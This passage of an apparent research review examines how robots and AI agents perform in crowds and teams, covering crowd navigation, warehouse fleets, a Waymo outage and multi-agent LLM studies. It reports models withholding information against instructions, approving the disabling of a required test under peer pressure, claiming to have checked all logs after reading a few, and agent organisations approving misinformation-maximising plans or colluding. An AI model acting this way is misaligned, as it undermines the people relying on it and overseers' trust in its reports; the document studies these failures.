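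A third version slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed likely. It was never unsafe, but it couldn't move forward above 0.55 people per square metre. A tester who scored only safety would have ranked it first, so crowd tests need to measure progress too.

### Success and collisions as crowds grow

Most later tests used much thinner crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) lists ten earlier robots that learned to navigate by trial and error, six of which were tested at no more than 0.1 people per square metre.

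Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots in a three-metre-square arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested them with up to 21. The table shows how often robots using each method reached their goal without a collision, over 500 episodes per crowd size.

| Method | 11 people (1.22 per m²) | 15 people (1.67) | 17 people (1.89) | 21 people (2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social, the new method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
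| PSS-Social without a cap on neighbours | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| ORCA, a geometric rule | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| SARL, an earlier learned method | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

The first two rows differ in whether the robot limits how many pedestrians it takes as input. Its neural network has a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians. PSS-Social fills slots for only the nearest few people and always leaves the rest blank. Without this limit, a crowd of more than 16 fills slots that were blank throughout training, and the robot fails. Tests with at most 15 people would have shown no difference between the two versions.

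Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026, *TASC*) tested a simulated service robot in a room ten metres square. They trained it with 0 to 10 pedestrians and ran 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes.

| Result | 5 people | 7 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 93.4% | 89.2% | 78.8% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 4.5% | 8.6% | 17.4% |
| Hit a wall | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Ran out of time | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
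| Average time when successful | 8.9 s | 9.3 s | 9.7 s |

Doubling the crowd nearly quadrupled collisions with pedestrians but added less than a second to successful trips. The robot rarely froze, partly because its training penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision.

Even with ten people, this room was less than a tenth as dense as Zhang and colleagues' arena, yet the robot failed more often than PSS-Social did. One reason is that the pedestrians all walked back and forth across a circle, so they tended to meet near its centre. The robot also couldn't sidestep or reverse. Average density is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know where people walk and how the robot moves.

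Malmir and colleagues had a robot stop moving forward whenever a collision seemed less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians present, its collision rate rose from 17.4% to 30.9%, and 14.0% of episodes ran out of time. The simulated pedestrians could steer around the robot but never slowed down for it, so they walked into it while it stood still. Real people would probably avoid many of these collisions, which is a reason to check how closely simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

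Two smaller sets of results also show performance worsening with density, but at very different levels:

- In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot in a simulated factory began to hit people above about 0.016 people per square metre. With 50 pedestrians, or 0.041 per square metre, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.
- In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), pedestrians ignored the robot completely. Every method did worse as the crowd grew from 10 to 30 people, and the best one still succeeded 88% of the time with 30.

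Robots can cope with crowds somewhat denser than those they trained in. PSS-Social lost about 8 percentage points when the crowd grew from 15 to 21 people. Malmir and colleagues also trained a robot with exactly seven pedestrians, and its success rate fell only from 86.2% with seven to 79.1% with ten. But a small increase in density can also cause a collapse, as it did for the version of PSS-Social without a cap.

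Neither study trained a robot at 0.1 people per square metre and tested it above 1, so they don't show whether a robot that navigates well in sparse crowds would still do so at ten times the density. SARL's results are discouraging. Its developers reported 100% success with five pedestrians, but its success rate was only 47% in Zhang and colleagues' least dense crowd, even after training at that density. The two simulators differ, so density may not explain the whole gap.

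### More robots in the same warehouse

Warehouse robots have an advantage over a robot among pedestrians, because one company can plan all their movements. Researchers call this planning problem *multi-agent path finding*. In the *lifelong* version, each robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one, and the main score is *throughput*, the number of tasks the fleet completes in a given time.

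More robots don't always complete more tasks. In *Enhancing Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Cache Mechanism* (2025), throughput barely changed between 64 and 256 robots, so each robot in the 256-robot fleet did about a quarter as much work as each robot in the 64-robot fleet. Adding still more robots can reduce total throughput because they block each other. Pedestrian flow has a similar peak, but there is no standard number of robots at which throughput peaks.

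The peak depends partly on the software that plans the routes. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) compares planners on layouts from Amazon and Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots. On the Symbotic layout, the planner RH-PBS was among the best at first but got much worse as density rose. PIBT, which plans only one step at a time, computed routes fastest but completed fewer tasks. In *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026), a planner that steers robots away from local congestion had about 30% more throughput than PIBT in a warehouse test with up to 10,000 robots.

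The layout matters too, and jams can take a long time to form. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) reports runs of 10,000 steps with 10,000 robots. In warehouses, its new method performed about as well as strong planners. On street maps of Berlin and Paris, the robots from some training runs kept traffic moving, but those from others formed jams that they never cleared. The jams formed in what seem to be large dead ends, where traffic has to leave the way it came in. A test of a few hundred steps could easily end before such jams form.

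Testers can separate the effect of the number of robots from the effect of their density by enlarging the map in proportion to the fleet. *GRAND* (2025) does this, keeping 0.35 robots for every location on the map. Its method for assigning tasks beat the previous best by about 10% on medium-sized maps and 4.3% on the largest. The method doesn't just send the nearest free robot. It reduced conflicts over routes by 20% in a test with 200 robots, so better task assignment can reduce congestion even at a fixed density.

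### The San Francisco power cut

Cars that depend on the same service can also get in each other's way without being close together. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

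Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets, which made the congestion worse. Waymo then paused its service, had cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

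Waymo doesn't say how many cars stopped or how long they waited, but an invented example shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Twelve operators can answer 1,440 requests an hour, so they can easily keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask four times per hour of driving, the operators can keep only 360 cars moving (360 × 4 = 1,440). The other 640 cars are stuck waiting, and each request takes about 27 minutes to clear.

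A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would show a delay of only 30 seconds. The wait grows long only when many cars need the same operators, which makes it an emergent failure.

Waymo's main fix is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, the backlog would disappear if each car sent fewer than 1.44 requests per hour of driving. The risk is that a car could proceed when an operator would have told it to wait. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that stopping when unsure is the usual precaution. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it can block traffic across a city if hundreds of cars do it at once.

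### Why a safe fleet can still block a city

In its account of the power cut, Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", but gives no crash rates.

A very low rate of injury crashes is compatible with what happened in San Francisco, because that rate leaves out most of the harm from a traffic jam. A stationary car rarely injures anyone, but it can delay a bus or an ambulance. Averages also hide rare events. If a fleet drives the same distance every day and its crash rate is ten times the usual rate on one day, its rate for the year rises by only about 2.5%.

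An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck for 0.1% of the year. If they get stuck independently, about one car is blocking a street at any moment, and other drivers can go around it. If they all get stuck for the same reason, the whole fleet stops at once for nearly nine hours. Human drivers can also cause gridlock when the lights fail, but they don't all wait for the same operators. Cars that run the same software are especially likely to fail together, like the similar software agents discussed earlier.

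Rates per mile also give little weight to dense traffic, because an hour at 5 miles per hour adds only a sixth as many miles as an hour at 30. Simulators such as MetaDrive can test driving in congestion directly, but a test could reproduce the San Francisco failure only if it also included the operators and their limited capacity.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the fleet would handle an earthquake properly. More miles of ordinary driving can't provide that proof, because they rarely include an emergency that affects every car at once.

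## Whether scores from solitary tests predict behaviour in a crowd

Scores from a solitary test could predict how models *rank* in a crowd or what *level* of performance they reach there. Suppose three models succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of episodes alone, and in 45%, 40% and 35% in a crowd. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, the highest possible. The correlation would also be 1 if the crowded scores were 9%, 8% and 7%, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show how well the models perform in a crowd.

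Knowing how models rank is enough to choose between them, but not to judge whether any of them is safe to use. A model could rank first and still leak a patient's records in 1 out of 1,000 solitary episodes and 1 out of 50 crowded ones.

### Ten agents that can help each other for free

The main evidence that solitary scores don't predict even how models rank in a crowd comes from a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten agents running on the same model into a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks that each require four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of pieces it holds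 and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so helping another agent doesn't change the helper's own earnings. But the agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system, so an agent that follows its instructions should always help.

The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as possible. An agent that makes its requests in one round can submit in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks, because agents sometimes already held everything they needed for a new task.

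The table shows tasks completed as a share of that ceiling, averaged over five runs. In the last two columns, software took over part of the agents' work.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
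| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the ceiling, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance in the game and general capability was 0.16.

### Unwilling or unable

Automating one side of each exchange helps explain the low scores. When the software requests every missing piece, the agents only have to send what others need and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests that they withhold information. When the software answers every request truthfully, agents can't withhold information from each other, so a low score suggests that they are bad at requesting it or at submitting tasks.

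By this test, o3 was unwilling and Gemini 2.5 Flash was incompetent. The agents' private notes support the finding about o3. A keyword search found explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

The diagnosis of o3-mini is less convincing. In the normal game, the model answered about 95% of the requests it received, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. It did much worse with automatic requests, but the software sends these for every agent in every round, so o3-mini may simply have struggled with the volume.

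The version with automatic replies is also this study's closest equivalent to a solitary test of the same task. Its scores correlate at about 0.55 with those in the normal game. The three best models in this version, GPT-5-mini, o3 and o3-mini, came fifth, seventh and third when they had to rely on other agents, so a buyer who had tested only each agent's own competence would probably have chosen badly.

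### Repairs that change the ranking

Yadav and colleagues tried three simple fixes, one of which was to spell out the best strategy in the instructions. This roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%, so that DeepSeek-R1 matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. A few sentences of instructions can therefore change which model does best in a group, and a buyer can't predict a model's rank from its solitary score without also knowing how the group will work.

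Another repair paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, as expected if o3 had been unwilling to send them. The last repair hid the other agents' earnings. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, from 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. This version also removed each agent's memory of its own private notes, so hiding the earnings may not have caused either change.

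Doubling the group from ten agents to 20 did less harm than the published efficiency figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is the share of tasks submitted out of those the agents had the information to finish, while the second is the number of finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the maximum possible with 20 agents. As a share of the maximum at each group size, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%, and o3 went from 17% to 18%. These models ranked in the top three at both sizes, so the test with ten agents predicted the leaders with 20 fairly well.

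Eight models are too few to show that capability and cooperation are unrelated. The measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.61 to 0.78. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would detect it only about a quarter of the time. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier. The study measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on which of two chat answers people prefer, and giving a pleasant answer is weak evidence that a model can do a job.

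### Stronger models are usually better teammates

Other experiments suggest that newer and stronger models do better in groups. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 did best on hidden-profile tasks, and newer models reached more truces and merged more of their code. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models could reach agreement in larger groups.

The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 current models on 240 tasks. Fourteen of the models were released in September or October 2026. Each model first works alone with all the facts, then joins a team of two to five in which one member follows a script. In most tasks, the scripted teammate behaves well in one version and causes a problem in another, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping quiet about a crucial fact.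 A model's teamwork score is its success rate when there is a problem, counting only the tasks it solved alone.

General capability predicted teamwork rank well. For 17 models, teamwork scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic work, coding, science and general knowledge. The correlation was this high even though the scoring excluded the tasks that each model couldn't do by itself. The correlation with LMArena, a chat rating of the kind Yadav and colleagues used, was only 0.76. The results from their eight models are compatible with a correlation of that size, so the two studies may not disagree.

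But most of the 0.92 correlation comes from the large differences between strong and weak models, and buyers usually choose among models of similar strength. The table shows the six models with the highest capability scores.

| Model | Capability index | Teamwork score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 65.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 |
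| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 74.5 |

These are also the six best teammates, so the index separates them from the rest, but within the group the correlation is about −0.5. Six models are too few to show that the order reverses, but the index is little help in choosing among them. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are less than a point apart on the index and 11 points apart as teammates.

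Smaller studies also find that performance alone and performance with others are generally related, with exceptions. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, models that did well alone tended to do well in pairs, but InternVL3.5 cooperated poorly despite doing well alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models alone and in pairs, and found that those that did well alone often did much worse together.

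### How far performance falls

A model's score in a crowd is harder to predict than its rank. Because Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that a model had solved alone, every model's solitary score on those tasks was effectively 100%. When a teammate caused a problem, scores at the models' default settings ranged from 19.1% to 76.6%. These scores were 20 to 47 points lower than in the trouble-free version.

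These losses show the effect a difficult teammate can have, rather than what happens in an average team. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost only about 3 points when they joined a team in which nothing went wrong. A solitary score could therefore be a good guide to a model's score in a well-behaved team but a very poor one if the team has a single troublemaker.

It is also unclear whether stronger models lose less when they work in teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with teams in settings where a simulated user could also act. Teams did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task domain that met the study's standards, and tied in the other. The loss averaged 28 points across the 12 combinations in the main analysis. The estimated effect of model capability on the gain from teamwork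 was slightly negative, but uncertain enough that the true effect could be positive.

### Failures that appear with sixteen teammates

Testing a model with one teammate can miss failures that occur in larger teams. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it approved in 8%, so the pressure mattered rather than the size of the team. Fable 5.1 approved in none of the runs with one requester and in 11% with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

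In another test, the model reviews its teammates' work for misconduct, and one teammate has deleted incriminating entries from a log. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 sometimes checked only a few logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Neither model did this when it had one or four teammates, but across the two models the rate rose to 21% of runs when there were eight and 74% when there were sixteen. Gemini 4 Argon did it in 6% of runs with sixteen, while Astra and Sol always read all the logs.

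The problem with the logs seems to come from the amount of work, so a solitary test might reveal it if one agent had sixteen logs to read. But a tester can't reproduce group pressure without other parties. Both failures would be easy to miss in a small team. With only one scripted teammate, all five of these models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct.

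### Organisations that are less ethical than their members

Solitary tests may also fail to predict whether agents follow ethical rules when they divide up a job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten scenarios, a simulated consultancy advises a client. Each is based on a real case in which a US regulator took action against a company, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team builds a product:

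- A news recommender has to attract as many views as possible, but false stories get more views.
- A hospital system decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs eight times as much as discharge, so the cheapest policy misses sick patients.

Every result has a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, a language model judged ethics by the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, the researchers measured how many false stories the product recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's.

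| Setting | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations were more effective and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more consultancy requests, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on those requests. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

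Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents divided the work. A manager would give each agent a narrow task, such as a financial projection, with instructions that often omitted the ethical constraints. Some consultancy agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a balanced way to rank stories but then approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

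Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between single agents and organisations in two settings, which shows that a better model can behave almost as well in an organisation as it does alone. With the news recommender, it made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. A tester who saw only the single agent's improvement couldn't have known whether the gap would shrink.

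The result doesn't apply to every model. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both arrangements, and organisations running on GPT-5-mini often failed because the agents couldn't format their emails correctly. All five models in the study date from 2025. The scenarios were also designed to set profit against ethics, so they don't show how often ordinary organisations of agents would go wrong.

### A comparison that would settle the question

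Premise 4 is too strong as stated. Solitary scores predict well which models will be much better or much worse in a team, but they predict poorly how the leading models will rank, how much performance each will lose, and which failures will occur when these depend on other agents' pressure or on how a group divides its work.

To settle whether solitary scores predict how models rank in a crowd, researchers would need to run about 30 current models on the same tasks, alone and in crowds of several sizes, with the same tools and instructions. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would detect it about 80% of the time, or somewhat less often because models from the same developer tend to be similar. Researchers should report the correlation among the top ten models separately, since including weak models can inflate the overall figure. To test whether solitary scores also predict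 the crowded scores themselves, they could use half the models to estimate how scores fall in a crowd, then check how accurately this predicts the crowded scores of the other half.

Vending-Bench has both a solitary and a crowded version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solitary version, in which each model runs a simulated business for a year, five times. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in one market. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But three models can finish in six orders, so the solitary and crowded rankings would match one time in six by chance.

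Small experiments with interacting agents may predict a crowd's behaviour better than solitary tests do. *Physics of Agents* (2026) estimates how strongly agents influence each other's opinions, then uses this to predict a group's answers to new questions and in new kinds of network. Kim and colleagues used model capability, measures of coordination and features of the task to predict the best way to organise the agents, and were correct for 87% of the configurations they had set aside for testing. Both methods require data from agents working together, which solitary tests can't provide.

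## How faithfully a simulated crowd stands in for a real one

A test in a crowded environment needs other parties, and the tester has to choose who or what will play them. A poor choice can make the agent look worse or better than it is. Simulated cars that never brake make a careful driver look dangerous, and simulated customers who never lose patience make a mediocre assistant look good.

### Six kinds of stand-in

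| Who plays the other parties | What they get right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | Every episode is the same, and rare problems can appear on demand | They carry on as planned when the agent does something unexpected |
| Replayed recordings | The behaviour is real | They respond to what happened in the recording, not to the tested agent |
| Rule-based pedestrians or drivers | They react, and thousands can run cheaply | They give way too readily or too rarely, depending on the rule |
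| Language models playing people | They can answer anything the agent writes | They are too polite, too well informed and too similar |
| Copies of the tested agent | They are as capable as the agents in many real deployments | They share the tested agent's habits and blind spots |
| Real people | They vary and surprise the agent as users would | They are expensive, learn between episodes and may only be playing a role |

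Scripts suit narrow questions, such as whether a model will approve an unsafe request, because every model then faces the same request. Copies are realistic for a project where a developer runs five copies of one coding agent, but less so for a marketplace where the agents come from different companies.

### A sound merge that counts as a crash

Developers of driverless cars often build a test from a real drive and replay every other vehicle exactly as it moved. This works until the tested car does something the original car didn't.

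Suppose that in the recording, a car waits on a slip road until a second car has passed. The developer puts a new driving system in control of the waiting car, and it merges before the second car arrives. It joins at the speed limit of 15 metres per second, 30 metres ahead of the second car, which is doing 20. A human driver in the second car who reacts after one second and brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, would match the merging car's speed with about 17 metres to spare. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed, gains 5 metres every second and hits the merging car after six seconds. The simulator records a crash, and the developer may make the system more cautious to prevent it.

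Rule-based drivers can cause the opposite error. If the new car merges only 7 metres ahead, a simulated driver that reacts instantly and brakes hard, at 4 metres per second squared, needs only about 3 of those metres. A person who takes a second to react closes 5 metres of the gap before braking, and hits the new car. The merge would pass in simulation even though it is dangerous on a real road.

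Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed vehicles greatly exaggerate how aggressive drivers are, while vehicles that follow simple rules tend to be too accommodating.

### What the Waymo challenge measures

Waymo set up the challenge to encourage simulated road users that fall between these extremes. Entrants receive a map and just over one second of a real traffic scene. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, because a real driver might reasonably do several different things.

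The score reflects how probable the real outcome was according to the simulations. For example, the 32 simulations of one car produce a range of speeds, and the score is higher if the real car's speeds were common among them. The 2023 version used nine measurements. Four covered speed and acceleration, three covered interactions such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object, and two covered the road user's position relative to the edge of the road. Collisions and leaving the road counted double.

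An exact copy of the real outcome scored only 0.722 out of 1, because the method pools speeds from the whole eight seconds. If a car spends half the time at 10 metres per second and half at 12, each speed has a probability of 0.5, so a perfect copy gets 0.5 for speed. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, and vehicles that simply kept their initial speed and direction scored 0.287.

Nothing scores higher than an exact copy of what happened, even though such a copy is a replay, the kind of traffic that fails in the merging example. Entrants can't submit one because they never see the real outcome. But the score measures only how closely simulated traffic matches that outcome, not how it would respond to a car that drives differently. Entrants also control the tested car themselves. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that running the simulated traffic with an independent driving system would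 be a valuable further test.

Scores from different years are not comparable. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), Waymo revises the measurements every year, and in 2025 it added one for running red lights. Vehicles with constant speed and direction scored 0.287 in 2023 and, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), 0.399 on the 2025 version. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator, but on the 2024 version, so it doesn't show that SUMO is better than the 2023 winner.

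Realistic driving is also different from good driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares cars that learned by driving among copies of themselves with a model that learned from 52 days of human driving. The self-taught cars scored 0.68 for realism, or 0.725 with a little human data. The model trained on human driving scored 0.755, but had more collisions and completed fewer tasks. In a scene from *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), an error in the recorded data made a real car appear to hit the edge of the road, and simulated cars lost marks for staying on the road.

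### Simulated customers are easier to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace τ-bench's simulated customer in 165 tasks. They compared the results with those of 31 simulated users, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was. The four models specially trained to imitate people made it look worse, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

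GPT-4o's messages show how a simulated customer can differ from a real one:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number immediately, while a person may just ask for help with a return, so the agent doesn't have to find out what is missing. The researchers combined behaviour, task success and customers' ratings into an index of how closely simulated users resemble people. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some of its habits more realistic,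 but in a small test it lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be higher or lower than its success rate with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. This made the average success rate with simulated users 50% by design. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%, but the differences at particular levels were much larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

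Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 20% will all fail about a third of the time. The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English, who succeeded 50.6% of the time, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who succeeded 39.4% of the time.

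An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. With the agent unchanged, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised success across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A tester who changed the simulated user between two versions of an agent could mistake such a gain for an improvement in the agent.

Both studies tested one customer at a time and had participants act out someone else's problem. The same errors could add up in a group. A simulated colleague who lists every scheduling constraint in the first message saves the assistant from asking, and sixteen such colleagues could remove much of the difficulty of arranging a meeting.

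### Societies of language models

Researchers also use groups of language models to study cooperation, markets and politics. A systematic review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), concludes that these researchers still do too little to check their simulations against reality.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with people by repeating a large human experiment. Hundreds of players formed a network, and in each round they chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the model closest to the human average, a Llama 4 model, so it matches that average partly because they selected it for doing so.

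Cooperation among the Llama agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it did among people, but individual agents varied less. In a network where everyone had about four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between individuals. The agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random made the rises and falls in cooperation more realistic in this network, but the remaining agents still followed different rules from people.

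A simulated crowd with too little variety is seriously flawed because, as the earlier congestion examples show, agents that act alike can overload a resource that varied people would share without trouble. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) therefore argues that simulated groups need about as much variety as the populations they represent.

Details that seem irrelevant can also change the outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same strategic personality, written as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by only one point, so a tester can't assume a result is fragile or robust without checking the model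 used.

### Turns, races and late messages

The software that runs a test controls when each agent acts and when its messages arrive. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that this scheduling often shapes what a group does, so realistic agents are not enough to make a simulation realistic.

A simulation in which agents take turns can hide failures. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds to read a shared file, decide on a change and save it. If colleagues save changes to the file at random, once every 90 seconds on average, there is a 20% chance that one of them does so during those 20 seconds. The agent may then overwrite the colleague's work. This is called a *race condition*, because the result depends on who finishes first. It can't happen in a test where each agent reads and saves within a single turn.

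In the dining philosophers experiment described earlier, agents running on three of the five models deadlocked only when they all acted at once, so simultaneous action can have a large effect. It also requires a rule for ties. When two agents reached for the same fork, Hasan and BusiReddyGari's software always gave it to the agent with the lower number. On a real server the winner may vary, which could cause failures that would never occur under a fixed rule.

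The way a test delivers messages can create failures as well as hide them. In the calendar test by Zou and colleagues, agents read new messages only at the start of their next turn, and the tester can limit the number of turns. The negotiation ends at that limit even if agents are still sending messages, so they may miss a meeting because they ran out of turns, not because they couldn't agree. The agents that placed group orders before reading their messages had a similar problem.

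*Async-RBench* (2026) compares how lead agents perform when they receive their subagents' results all at once or one at a time. All nine agents tested had lower success rates when the results arrived separately. Telling three of them to rebuild their plans after every result improved their responses by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Real subagents rarely finish at the same moment, so a test that delivers all the results at once may overstate how well the lead agent will do in practice.

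### Watching agents in real conditions

Some researchers avoid simulation by putting agents in a real setting and recording what happens. The longest-running example here is AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest. It gives agents from several companies open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, and lets them use email, websites and social media as a person would (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). It began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours a day (Kozobarich, 2026, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

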